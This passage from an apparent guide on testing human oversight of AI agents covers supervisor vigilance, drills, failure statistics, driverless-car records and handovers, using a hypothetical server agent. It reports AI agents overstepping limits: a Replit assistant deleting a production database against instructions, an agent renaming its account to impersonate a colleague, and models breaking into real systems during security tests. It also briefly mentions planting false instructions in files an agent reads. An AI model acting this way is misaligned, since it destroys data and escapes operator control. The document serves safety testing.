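One earlier review concluded that a time budget of less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and another that 10 seconds seems adequate. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a figure because their data are averages, which can't show how often drivers would crash. Only five of the experiments used a real car.

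Testers should record whether the supervisor's action was correct as well as when it came. An engineer who responds within three seconds by shutting down the whole agent halfway through a database update may do more damage than the deletion she was trying to stop. Several of the experiments found that drivers under pressure responded fast but braked or steered dangerously hard. Liang (2025) credits the meta-analysis with showing that longer time budgets lead to better takeovers as well as slower ones, but Zhang and colleagues measured only time and attribute the finding about quality to an earlier review of eleven studies.

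### Testing a surprise

The second takeover was one second faster than the first, which is a large difference when the average is 2.72 seconds. After the first takeover, participants know what the experiment is about and wait for the next failure. Because 92 of the 129 experiments tested the same people under several conditions, the published averages probably understate how long a driver who has never had to take over before would need.

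A better test gives each participant a long uneventful period and then one event without warning. Half an hour is a sensible minimum, since the decline in Mackworth's experiment was steepest within that time. Testers shouldn't tell participants that something will go wrong. They can truthfully say that the session is for evaluating a dashboard, and explain the rest afterwards.

*Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) used a design like this, with one automation failure in a 30-minute session. Some participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while monitoring the engines, some only monitored the engines, and others did a simple visual task. In the groups with several jobs or the simple visual task, more people detected the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who only monitored the engines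 did equally well in both periods. Testers can see whether performance declines without surprising anyone twice by giving different participants the event at different times.

The side tasks should be ones that supervisors really do. For the server engineer, these might be writing code, answering support requests and looking at her phone. Testers should let her choose when to switch tasks, because an instruction to keep checking the dashboard would be a reminder that she doesn't have at work.

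The test also needs a realistic number of systems per supervisor. With one server agent, the engineer gets about 109 alerts a month. If each takes ten minutes to check and they all arrive in a 160-hour working month, she spends 11 per cent of her time on them. With five agents she spends 57 per cent, so more than half of new alerts have to wait while she checks another one. A test with a single agent would miss most of this delay.

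Some participants should get a false alert instead of the real event. Otherwise, an engineer who stops the agent at every alert would get a perfect score. Testers should report wrong interventions separately, as they do with an approver's wrong rejections.

This design needs many participants because each provides only about one valid observation. To estimate a late-response rate of 12 per cent to within 5 percentage points either way, testers need around 160 people. A company with twelve engineers can't reach that number with its own staff. It could recruit outside engineers, who don't know its servers, or accept a less precise estimate and supplement it with tests during normal work.

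### Tests that continue in service

Airports have run such tests for years. Many X-ray machines use *threat image projection*, which inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds or fails to respond, a message reveals that the threat was fake. Screeners are approvers rather than supervisors, because they decide whether to let each bag through, but the method would also work for supervisors watching a dashboard.

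It has two advantages over a laboratory session. Screeners face the images during an ordinary shift, when they are as tired and bored as usual, and the machine can collect results for each person over months. The messages also give screeners feedback, which improved performance in Mackworth's experiments.

But the inserted images test only whether a screener recognises a picture. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had smuggled mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. In an undercover test, screeners can fail at any stage, including when they search a passenger after an alarm. A company that showed fake alerts on its dashboard would also miss later failures if it measured only how fast engineers clicked on them. It could instead let the agent start deleting a dummy volume and see whether the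 engineer stops it.

Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they will then stop trusting it. She cited a study in which people made the decisions themselves and found that checking the computer only added to their work. Telling engineers immediately that a fault was a drill should reduce this problem, since they have no reason to count a drill against the agent.

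Regular drills also change what the test measures. An engineer who has had one every month for a year is no longer surprised, but that doesn't invalidate the results while the drills continue, because she is equally ready for a real event. The company shouldn't keep quoting the results after the drills stop. Twelve engineers with one drill each per month provide 144 responses a year, but these are less informative than responses from 144 different people, because some engineers are consistently faster than others.

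### Two responses that companies assumed

Boeing's 737 MAX had a system called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Pilots could counteract it with switches on the control column, or cut off the motor it used. In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported that when Boeing assessed the risk of MCAS activating by mistake, it had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond immediately and correctly. Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would, but it hadn't simulated the faults that could cause MCAS to do this.

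In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight. They also set off several warnings, including a control column that shook to signal a stall. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The NTSB found that the crews had not responded as Boeing assumed. Boeing's simulator test had included MCAS activating but left out the warnings that made the failure hard to understand. The NTSB recommended that such assessments consider every alert pilots would face at the same time.

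Another crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft with the same fault the day before and landed safely after cutting off the motor, which would have counted as a success in a test. But a 2020 report by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives describes a simulator trial in which a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation, and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. One slow response can't show how common slow responses are, but it was a good reason to test more pilots.

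The other case involved a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, while driving itself, it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled her bicycle across a road. The NTSB found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never predicted her path correctly. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for any driver to react. The person behind the wheel was supposed to be watching the road, but she had been looking at her phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

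The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and also criticised Uber for doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Some months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew from two people to one. Cameras in its cars filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. They could have used the footage to learn how often operators looked away, without running an experiment.

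Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that effective oversight requires the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, good intentions, and control over one's own actions, including one's attention. Their example is a person who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Boredom doesn't excuse watching a phone at the wheel, but if most people would eventually lose attention in a job, replacing the person who did so won't make the job much safer.

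### Supervisors of AI agents

A test of attention on one afternoon can't show whether supervisors are losing skills they will need next year. Bainbridge expected this loss in industrial plants, because physical skills deteriorate without use and people find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom need. She worried that the first automated plants depended on former manual operators, whose skills later generations wouldn't have. An operator usually has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

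*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents. Oversight depends on critical thinking, sustained attention and knowledge of the task, and people who delegate their work to an agent get less practice in all three. New staff may never develop them. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on the reactions of people who no longer check carefully, the training may reinforce the weak oversight.

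Their position paper reports no measurements of its own. Some of its most relevant evidence comes from research by Dhanorkar and colleagues on experienced developers who oversee coding agents. These developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and often work. The findings show that supervisors may check something other than what the agent actually did, but not that the same people used to check more carefully.

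For a measured loss of skill, the best evidence I would expect a sceptic to accept comes from medicine.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who look for growths in the bowel. Before their clinics introduced an AI system that highlights suspicious areas, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, that figure fell to 22.4 per cent when they worked without the system. The study wasn't randomised, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the drop.

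Evidence about agents is less direct. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code let it work without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. This is some evidence that people don't simply stop paying attention. But users may interrupt because they have changed their minds rather than to correct the agent, and the data don't show how many harmful actions they failed to stop. The Department of Defense acknowledges that its measures of how people and autonomous systems work together are also not yet comprehensive or mature.

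The server company could measure skill loss by having its engineers diagnose a few faults on a copy of the servers every six months, without the agent's help, and comparing the results with earlier ones. It should report new engineers' results separately, since colleagues who once did the work by hand could raise the average and hide the new engineers' inexperience.

The company could also test a remedy. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. She added that nobody can simulate unknown faults, so training should teach general strategies rather than fixed responses. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating supervisors and training them to recognise fatigue. The company could have half of its twelve engineers do routine maintenance by hand one day a fortnight, then check whether they diagnose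 faults better than the rest. With so few engineers, only a large difference would be visible.

### Multiplying the links

To estimate how many harmful actions supervision prevents, testers multiply the success rates of the stages. Suppose the monitor detects 90 per cent of harmful actions, the engineer notices 80 per cent of those alerts, she responds in time to 88 per cent of the ones she notices, and 90 per cent of her timely responses are correct:

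0.90 × 0.80 × 0.88 × 0.90 ≈ 0.57

Supervision then stops about 57 per cent of harmful actions, so 4.3 of the server agent's 10 harmful actions get through each month. No single figure in the chain looks alarming. The 88 per cent is the share of responses that arrive in time, given the 12 per cent calculated earlier as late.

The company can also use the formula to decide what to improve. A perfect monitor would raise the total to 63 per cent. If the engineer noticed 90 per cent of alerts instead of 80 per cent, the total would rise to 64 per cent, and this change might require only a louder sound.

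Each rate has to apply to the cases that passed the previous stage. If testers measure noticing in one experiment and correct handling in another, where everyone is already looking at the screen, the product of the two rates may be too high. An engineer who notices an alert late has less time to understand it and is more likely to make a mistake. The safest check is to run some tests from the fault to the final outcome and count how often the supervisor prevents the harm. These tests also need a large sample. If 17 of 30 people stop the harmful action, the 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from about 39 to 73 per cent.

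Averages across shifts can also mislead. If a third of alerts arrive at night, an engineer who notices 80 per cent of alerts overall might notice 95 per cent during the day but only 50 per cent at night. With the other rates unchanged, supervision would stop about 68 per cent of harmful actions during the day and 36 per cent at night.

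## Human out of the loop: testing autonomous operation

When nobody is on duty, all 10 harmful actions the server agent attempts each month go ahead unless a built-in limit blocks them. According to the Department of Defense, this kind of autonomy moves responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

Before the company lets the agent run alone, its testers have to show that harmful actions are rare enough across the operating conditions, and that the agent follows the intent of its instructions even when they are vague. Suppose the company will accept at most one harmful action in 10,000, or about one a month. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, requires testers to set such a limit before the test so that they can't choose one afterwards to suit the results. If the evidence is too weak to show that the agent stays within the limit, the claim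 counts as "unresolved", which doesn't mean the agent is safe.

### How many clean actions are enough?

Suppose each action does harm with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* harmless actions in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were one in 10,000, a run of 30,000 harmless actions would happen only about 5 per cent of the time, so an agent that manages one probably has a lower rate. To find the run length for any limit, testers set this chance equal to 0.05 and solve for *n*:

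*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call it the *rule of three*. After *n* clean trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. A demonstration with 100 clean actions therefore can't rule out a harm rate of 3 per cent, which is thirty times the server agent's actual rate.

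Each harmful action during the test raises the number needed to show a rate of at most one in 10,000:

| Harmful actions in the test | Actions needed | Months of the agent's work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 47,000 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 105,000 | 10.5 |

An agent that meets the limit can still fail the test. If its true rate is one in 20,000, half the limit, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 actions without harm. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) accounts for both possible mistakes, passing a bad system and failing a good one. To give the server agent about a four-in-five chance of passing at that rate, the testers would need about 194,000 actions, more than a year and a half of work, and would have to allow up to 12 harmful ones. An agent with a true rate of one in 100,000 would pass the 30,000-action test 74 per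 cent of the time, so the company may find it cheaper to improve the agent than to lengthen the test.

Repeated attempts make the test less trustworthy. An agent whose rate of harmful actions is exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the company makes a trivial change after each failure and starts again, the same agent has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. The requirement of 30,000 clean actions also assumes that testers recognise every harmful action. If they recognise only 80 per cent, they need 37,500 actions with no harm detected.

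The company can collect some of this evidence while its engineers still approve each action. Three months of approvals produce 30,000 proposals, and experts can judge what each would have done if nobody had stopped it. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, reports that developers of self-driving cars similarly analysed what a car would have done alone after a trained operator took control. Judging 30,000 proposals at a minute each would take 500 hours. The evidence is also incomplete, because once an approver rejects a proposal, the agent's later proposals are no longer the ones it would have made unattended.

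### Why repeated trials count for less

The rule of three assumes independent trials. Suppose testers run 300 different maintenance jobs 100 times each and see no harm in 30,000 runs. If the agent handles a given job in much the same way every time, those runs amount to roughly 300 independent trials, and the upper bound is closer to 1 per cent than to 0.01 per cent.

The usual correction, when testers run each job *m* times, is:

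effective number of trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same job, from 0 if their outcomes are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. With *ρ* at 0.5, the 30,000 runs provide as much information as about 594 independent ones, and the upper bound is 0.5 per cent. Testers can't estimate *ρ* from a test without failures, so the cautious choice is to count only distinct jobs. Car engineers also have to choose what to count. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which covers the laser sensors that detect objects around a car, applies the rule of three to independent units, each of which can be one frame or a whole recorded sequence. A thousand consecutive frames of the same parked lorry are not independent, so they should not count as a thousand units.

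Agents' failures cluster by task. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 language models 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or granting access to an application, and ran each task 20 times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 per cent of single runs. It succeeded all 20 times on 47.5 per cent of tasks, compared with the roughly 0.03 per cent expected if every run had independently had a 66.5 per cent chance of success.

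An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, with independent runs, has a 43 per cent chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. An agent that always succeeds at 90 per cent of tasks and always fails at the rest has the same average success rate. It has a 90 per cent chance of completing eight repeats of one randomly chosen task, but only a 43 per cent chance of completing eight different tasks. A company that will give its agent a mixture of jobs should therefore expect a chance close to 43 per cent of completing eight in a row, even if the agent is perfectly consistent.

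Two other results fall between these extremes. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a 2024 retail customer service benchmark that popularised this kind of scoring for agents. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) varied the records and details of each task instead of repeating it exactly.

| Test | One run | Every run | Every run, if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, same task 20 times | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.03% |
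| GPT-4o, same task 8 times | 61% | 25% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 10 versions of a task | 78.7% | 40.6% | 9% |

Repeating a job exactly helps testers find jobs that usually go well but occasionally go badly, which a single run would probably miss. New versions of a job show whether the agent can handle the next disk as well as it handled the last one. For a fixed number of runs, varying the job more gives better evidence about the harm rate.

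These scores measure success, but a failed task may do no harm. An agent that gives up on a full disk has failed, but it hasn't deleted anything. Li and colleagues checked the final state of the records for wrong, missing or extra changes, and found that many failed runs had made valid changes and ended normally. A log that shows only valid commands and a closing message is therefore poor evidence that the work is right.

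Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency and safety separately in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. For a task with success rate *p*, their consistency score is (2*p* − 1)². It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds nine times in ten, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that deleted volume 14 on every run would score 1 for consistency. For safety, they record how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the violations are. They keep this result out of the overall reliability score so that good behaviour elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster. Across 15 models released over two years, they found that reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose.

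### The record of driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock used the rule of three to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to drive before anyone could call them as safe as human drivers. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet was no worse, its cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove safety by test driving alone before selling the cars.

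That fleet became Waymo, which now carries passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 3 instead of 58), and 82 per cent fewer crashes causing any injury (roughly 180 instead of 1,020).

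The comparison group is all drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas and on the same types of road. Waymo excludes motorways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human figures for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, an estimated 32 per cent of the total, but makes no such adjustment for serious injuries. It counts every crash involving its cars, whoever was at fault.

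An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, supports the main finding with less data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same places. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The 68 per cent figure is based on 64 crashes and depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes a reasonable person would report. It varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

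The evidence on deaths is weaker. Waymo's mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure assumed no deaths, and Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare fatal crashes. Philip Koopman, a researcher on self-driving safety, told The New Republic, in *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, that Waymo would need a billion miles. Human drivers would cause about 11 deaths over that distance at the 2013 rate, so Waymo could show a lower rate with 95 per cent confidence if its cars were involved in no more than five deaths.

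Critics also question who did the research and which roads it covers. Gizmodo notes that Waymo's employees co-wrote much of the research on its website, and that about a quarter of human driving is on motorways, where Waymo's cars had driven little before November 2025. Waymo replies that the papers passed peer review and that its raw data are public. The IIHS result makes it less likely that bias explains the whole difference, but it doesn't address the objection about motorways.

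An average driver may also be too easy to beat, since the average includes people who are drunk or half asleep. A report by Impact NYC compared Waymo with New York's for-hire drivers and found Waymo had fewer injury crashes but a higher rate of crashes with a serious injury or death. Andrew Miller, who writes the transport newsletter *Changing Lanes*, rejects that finding. Waymo says no public data allow a proper comparison with taxis across a wide range of crashes. Taxi drivers would still be the more useful comparison for a city deciding whether to replace taxis with robotaxis.

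Counting crashes regardless of fault may make the cars' driving look worse than it is. The Understanding AI article *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined reports of 78 crashes serious enough to injure somebody or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. But leaving those crashes out could hide faults in the cars' own driving, because a car that brakes unpredictably could cause others to hit it.

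Nobody can calculate a crash rate for other companies. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that American regulators require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and that only Waymo publishes its mileage. The server company would have the same problem if it logged harmful deletions but not the total number of actions.

Waymo's record also doesn't show how its cars would perform without remote help, because they can request information from an employee in unusual situations. The record combines many versions of the software, since dividing the miles by version would leave too few for each. Waymo assesses each new version separately before release. A company that replaces the model inside its server agent can't assume that the old agent's 30,000 clean actions apply to the new one.

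### Searching for rare failures

Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, argue that statistical sampling can't solve the testing problem, because testers usually don't know how often each combination of circumstances will occur in use. They recommend searching for the circumstances in which a system decides badly. More recently, researchers working on operational design domains (another name for operating conditions) have tried to supply the missing frequencies by modelling the probability of different conditions and drawing random test cases from the model. The server company could do this for routine work, since its logs show how often each job comes up, but the logs won't help with a migration it has never attempted.

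*Scenario sampling* means dividing the operating conditions into types, testing each one, and weighting the results by how common each type is. Suppose 98 per cent of the agent's actions are routine and do harm once in 20,000, while 2 per cent happen during migrations and do harm once in 500:

0.98 × 1/20,000 + 0.02 × 1/500 ≈ 0.9 in 10,000

The agent meets its limit, but migrations cause almost half of the harm. If they doubled to 4 per cent of actions, the rate of harm would rise to about 1.3 in 10,000 and the agent would exceed its limit without having changed. A random sample of 30,000 actions would include only about 600 from migrations, so it makes sense to test migrations more heavily than their share of the work.

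In a *boundary search*, testers look for the point where the agent starts to fail. If it works well with an hour-old inventory but deletes the wrong volumes with a week-old one, they can try half a week, then keep halving the remaining range. Seven tests narrow that range to a little over an hour, provided that there is only one such point. When many factors vary at once, testers need software to run the search. One method, *adaptive stress testing*, uses an algorithm that learns which sequences of disturbances are likely to cause a failure.

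Testers can also change details that should not matter. Rabanser and colleagues reword the instructions, rename or reorder data fields, and make tools time out, then divide the agent's accuracy under these changes by its normal accuracy. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80 to 60 per cent scores 0.75. The server agent should delete the same files whether it is asked to "clear" a disk or "free up" a disk.

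In *adversarial tests*, someone tries to make the agent fail, for example by putting a false instruction in a file it will read. A failure rate isn't very informative, because an attacker who finds a trick that works can use it every time. Testers can instead report how much time, skill and access the attackers needed. A search for failures also can't show how often the agent will cause harm in use, because it deliberately targets cases where failure is likely. If it finds 40 harmful cases in 1,000 attempts, the agent's rate of harm in use isn't 4 per cent.

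An average rate can also hide the size of the worst loss. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time. Fifty copies of the server agent that read the same faulty inventory could delete fifty volumes in one night, with nobody to notice after the first. Testers should therefore run several copies together and measure how much damage a single cause can do.

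### Checking the simulation against real trials

Most of these tests are too dangerous or too slow to run on real servers. A simulation can produce years of unusual nights in a few days, but its results are reliable only to the extent that it behaves like the real servers.

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers can make tests more realistic in steps. A neural network that controls which way a spacecraft points first runs in a simple simulation, then in a more detailed one. Next it runs on the flight processor, and after that with real sensors and motors. Robots or low-friction platforms can then imitate the spacecraft's movement before a test in orbit. At each step, the system must meet set criteria before moving on, and engineers learn what their simulation leaves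 out by comparing simulated and real behaviour.

They also insist on *closed-loop* testing, in which the system's decisions change what happens next. Spacecraft tests have often used recorded data, with which testers can check that the software runs but not where its decisions would lead. The server company would make the same mistake if it replayed last month's logs and recorded what the agent proposed. The logs would still include volume 14 after the agent proposed deleting it. If the agent deleted the volume on a working copy of the servers, a program that needs it would crash, and testers could see whether the agent's attempt to repair the program made things worse.

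To check the copy, the company could run a few hundred ordinary jobs on both the copy and the real servers, with an engineer approving each real action. If the agent proposes different actions or the same action has different effects, the copy needs work. The company can't safely check destructive actions, such as deleting a customer database, this way, even though those are the actions it most needs the copy to simulate accurately. For those, it could use a dummy database on real equipment.

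Simulation can also provide evidence about events too rare to count. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about known kinds of fatal crash, but it can't show whether the software would cause crashes that people don't.

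### Turning commanded intent into limits

Rabanser and colleagues report that an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database against its instructions. A tester could detect that violation easily because somebody had written the limit down. People often leave such limits unsaid, so testers have to write out what a reasonable engineer would have meant.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a task with four parts that fit this purpose. For "free up some space", they might be:

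| Part of the task | Possible check |
|---|---|
| Goal | At least 20 per cent of the disk is free |
| Invariants, which must stay true | Every customer record has a readable copy, and every service responds |
| Authorised actions | Compressing logs, emptying temporary folders, deleting volumes with a verified backup |
| Budget | 50 commands and 30 minutes |

The agent completes the task if the goal is true at the end. It completes it within the commanded intent only if every action was authorised and the invariants held. It can also stop safely without finishing, if the task allows that. Some test jobs should be impossible within the limits, such as freeing space on a full disk that holds only customer data. The agent should then stop and report the problem, but one that optimises only for free space may delete the data instead.

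One run that Wang and colleagues describe shows why testers need the list of authorised actions. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some software. Instead of looking for him, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. A test that checked only the goal would record that the agent hadn't obtained the software, but would miss that it had changed an identity record without permission.

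Checks during the run can find problems sooner. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents and found that the original fault typically came 18 per cent of the way through. In 72 per cent of the runs, evidence against the mistake appeared before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. An AI model did the classification, and because the sample contained only failures, it can't show how often agents notice a mistake and recover. The findings suggest that testers should check the invariants after each change to the servers. A check at the end would miss the temporary loss of a customer record that disappears at step 5 and is restored from a backup at step 40.

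The written limits may be incomplete. Testers can ask experienced engineers to review a random sample of runs that passed every check and say whether they would have wanted those results. If the engineers accept all of 300 independent runs, the share with an unwritten violation is below about 1 per cent by the rule of three. That upper bound is a hundred times the company's limit for harmful actions, so the review is mainly useful for finding missing rules, not for proving that there are none.

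### Diagnosis without a doctor

Medical trials of systems that diagnose by themselves are designed differently from trials of aids for doctors. The best-known early example, Michael Abràmoff and colleagues' *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System* (2018), enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care sites. Ordinary clinic staff with a few hours of training photographed the patients' eyes, and the system decided whether each patient had more than mild diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness.

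The researchers compared the system's answers with those of a specialist reading centre, which had more detailed images. The system detected 87.2 per cent of patients with the disease, above the trial's target of 85 per cent, and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those without it, above the target of 82.5 per cent. It gave an answer for 96.1 per cent of patients whose eyes the reading centre could assess. The FDA authorised the system that year.

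The 95 per cent interval for the detection rate ran from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent. *R-BED* requires the whole margin of error to meet the limit, so a claim of at least 85 per cent would have stayed unresolved. The system missed about one in eight patients with the disease, and no doctor was there to recheck their images.

A trial of an aid for doctors, such as the one by Goh and colleagues, measures something else.

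| | Diagnosis without a doctor | Aid for a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Patients like those who will use the system | Doctors like those who will use the aid |
| Comparison | The system's answer with the best available diagnosis | Doctors with the aid and doctors without it |
| Main results | Missed disease, false alarms, patients without an answer | The quality of the doctors' decisions |
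| If the system can't answer | It has failed to serve the patient | The doctor can carry on without it |

A trial of a system that assists doctors also needs enough doctors to allow for the differences between them, as in multi-reader studies of radiologists. If the system will work without a doctor, the trial needs patients who haven't been specially selected and photographs taken by the staff who will take them in practice, because nobody will correct for a bad picture later.

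In a later trial of autonomous eye screening, Ipp and colleagues (2021) tested a system called EyeArt with 942 people. It detected 95.5 per cent of eyes with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 85.0 per cent of the rest. It could assess only 87.4 per cent of eyes without drops to widen the pupils, and 97.4 per cent when staff used drops where necessary. A clinic that has no time for drops would therefore get results for fewer eyes than the second figure suggests.

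An eye doctor may well be more accurate than an autonomous system, but can only detect disease in patients who attend. Wolf and colleagues (2024) tested whether autonomous screening gets more people examined. They randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to an immediate AI eye examination at their diabetes clinic or to the usual referral to an eye doctor. All of the first group completed an examination within six months, compared with 22 per cent of the second.

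The server company should likewise compare its unattended agent with what happens at night without it. If a full disk now goes unfixed until an engineer arrives at eight, the company should count both the hours of failed service the agent prevents and the data it destroys. It should also count the jobs the agent declines, because an agent that attempts only the easiest tenth of its work could have a very low harm rate and still leave disks full.

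### Containing the test

Testing an unattended agent can do real harm, because testers push it towards failure with nobody approving its actions. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to conceal what they did. A test environment therefore has to contain an agent regardless of where the agent believes it is. Before the server company starts a trial, somebody other than the agent should confirm that the copy can't reach the real servers, and the copy should contain no working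 passwords or customer data. Even though the agent being tested works alone, the company also needs a person to watch the boundary throughout the test and cut the connection if anything crosses it.

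## Testing changes of level and the absent human

The server company might want to approve deletions by day and let the agent work alone at night. The level of oversight would then change at least twice a day, and again whenever the agent met a problem at night and paged an engineer. For such systems, the Department of Defense advises testers to run trials with and without people, to include cases where a person is supposed to step in but nobody does, and to test each change between levels. Its guidebook adds that a smooth change at a critical time from working alone to waiting for approval can be key to a system's trustworthiness.

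Three levels allow six changes, counting each direction separately. When an agent switches from approval to unattended work at six in the evening, forty proposals may still be waiting for an answer. If the switch removes the need for consent, the agent may carry out all forty, including any that the engineer was about to reject. Testers can check this by deliberately leaving a faulty proposal in the queue and ending the shift. In the morning, the agent may be halfway through a job when approval resumes, so the first proposal the engineer sees could be step seven of twelve.

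### Why passing at both levels isn't enough

Suppose the company has tested the agent alone and the engineer as its approver, and finds both results acceptable. It now lets the agent work alone but has it ask the engineer on call whenever it is unsure. The agent asks about 100 of its 10,000 actions a month, and these include 6 of the 10 harmful ones. The harm to expect is:

harmful actions it doesn't ask about + harmful actions it asks about × (1 − catch rate after a handover)

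If the engineer catches 80 per cent, as she did in her approval test, this is 4 + 6 × 0.2, or 5.2 harmful actions a month. But in that test she was at her desk and had approved the earlier steps herself. If the page wakes her at three in the morning and she catches only 40 per cent, 7.6 go through.

She could also do better than 80 per cent. Six per cent of the agent's requests are harmful, compared with 0.1 per cent of its ordinary proposals, and people miss fewer errors when errors are common. But the requests cover the agent's hardest cases, which could make errors harder to catch. The company's tests can't show which effect is larger, because neither test included a handover.

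The two tests also began with the servers in good order, but a handover can come in the middle of a job. Even if the agent and the engineer can each move a database safely, the move can fail if the agent stops after copying half of the tables and the engineer, not knowing this, starts over.

### Six failures and a test for each

A handover needs a *fallback*, the safe state or behaviour a system adopts when it can't continue and no person takes over. For the server agent, the fallback might be to stop making changes, undo any half-finished job and leave every service running.

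| Failure | Test | Evidence of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks for help too late | Start a job that will exceed the agent's limits at a known moment | Even slow engineers have time to respond |
| Nobody answers | Tell the engineer on call to ignore the page | The agent reaches its fallback alone |
| The engineer takes over without understanding the situation | Hand over in the middle of a job and freeze the screen | She knows which steps are complete and chooses a correct next one |
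| The connection fails | Cut it before the request, after the request and after the reply | The agent never acts on a missing or outdated reply |
| Several agents ask at once | Cause one fault that affects them all | The most urgent request comes first and the others can wait safely |
| Nobody knows who is in control | Have the engineer and the agent change the same server | Only one of them can act, and the engineer knows which |

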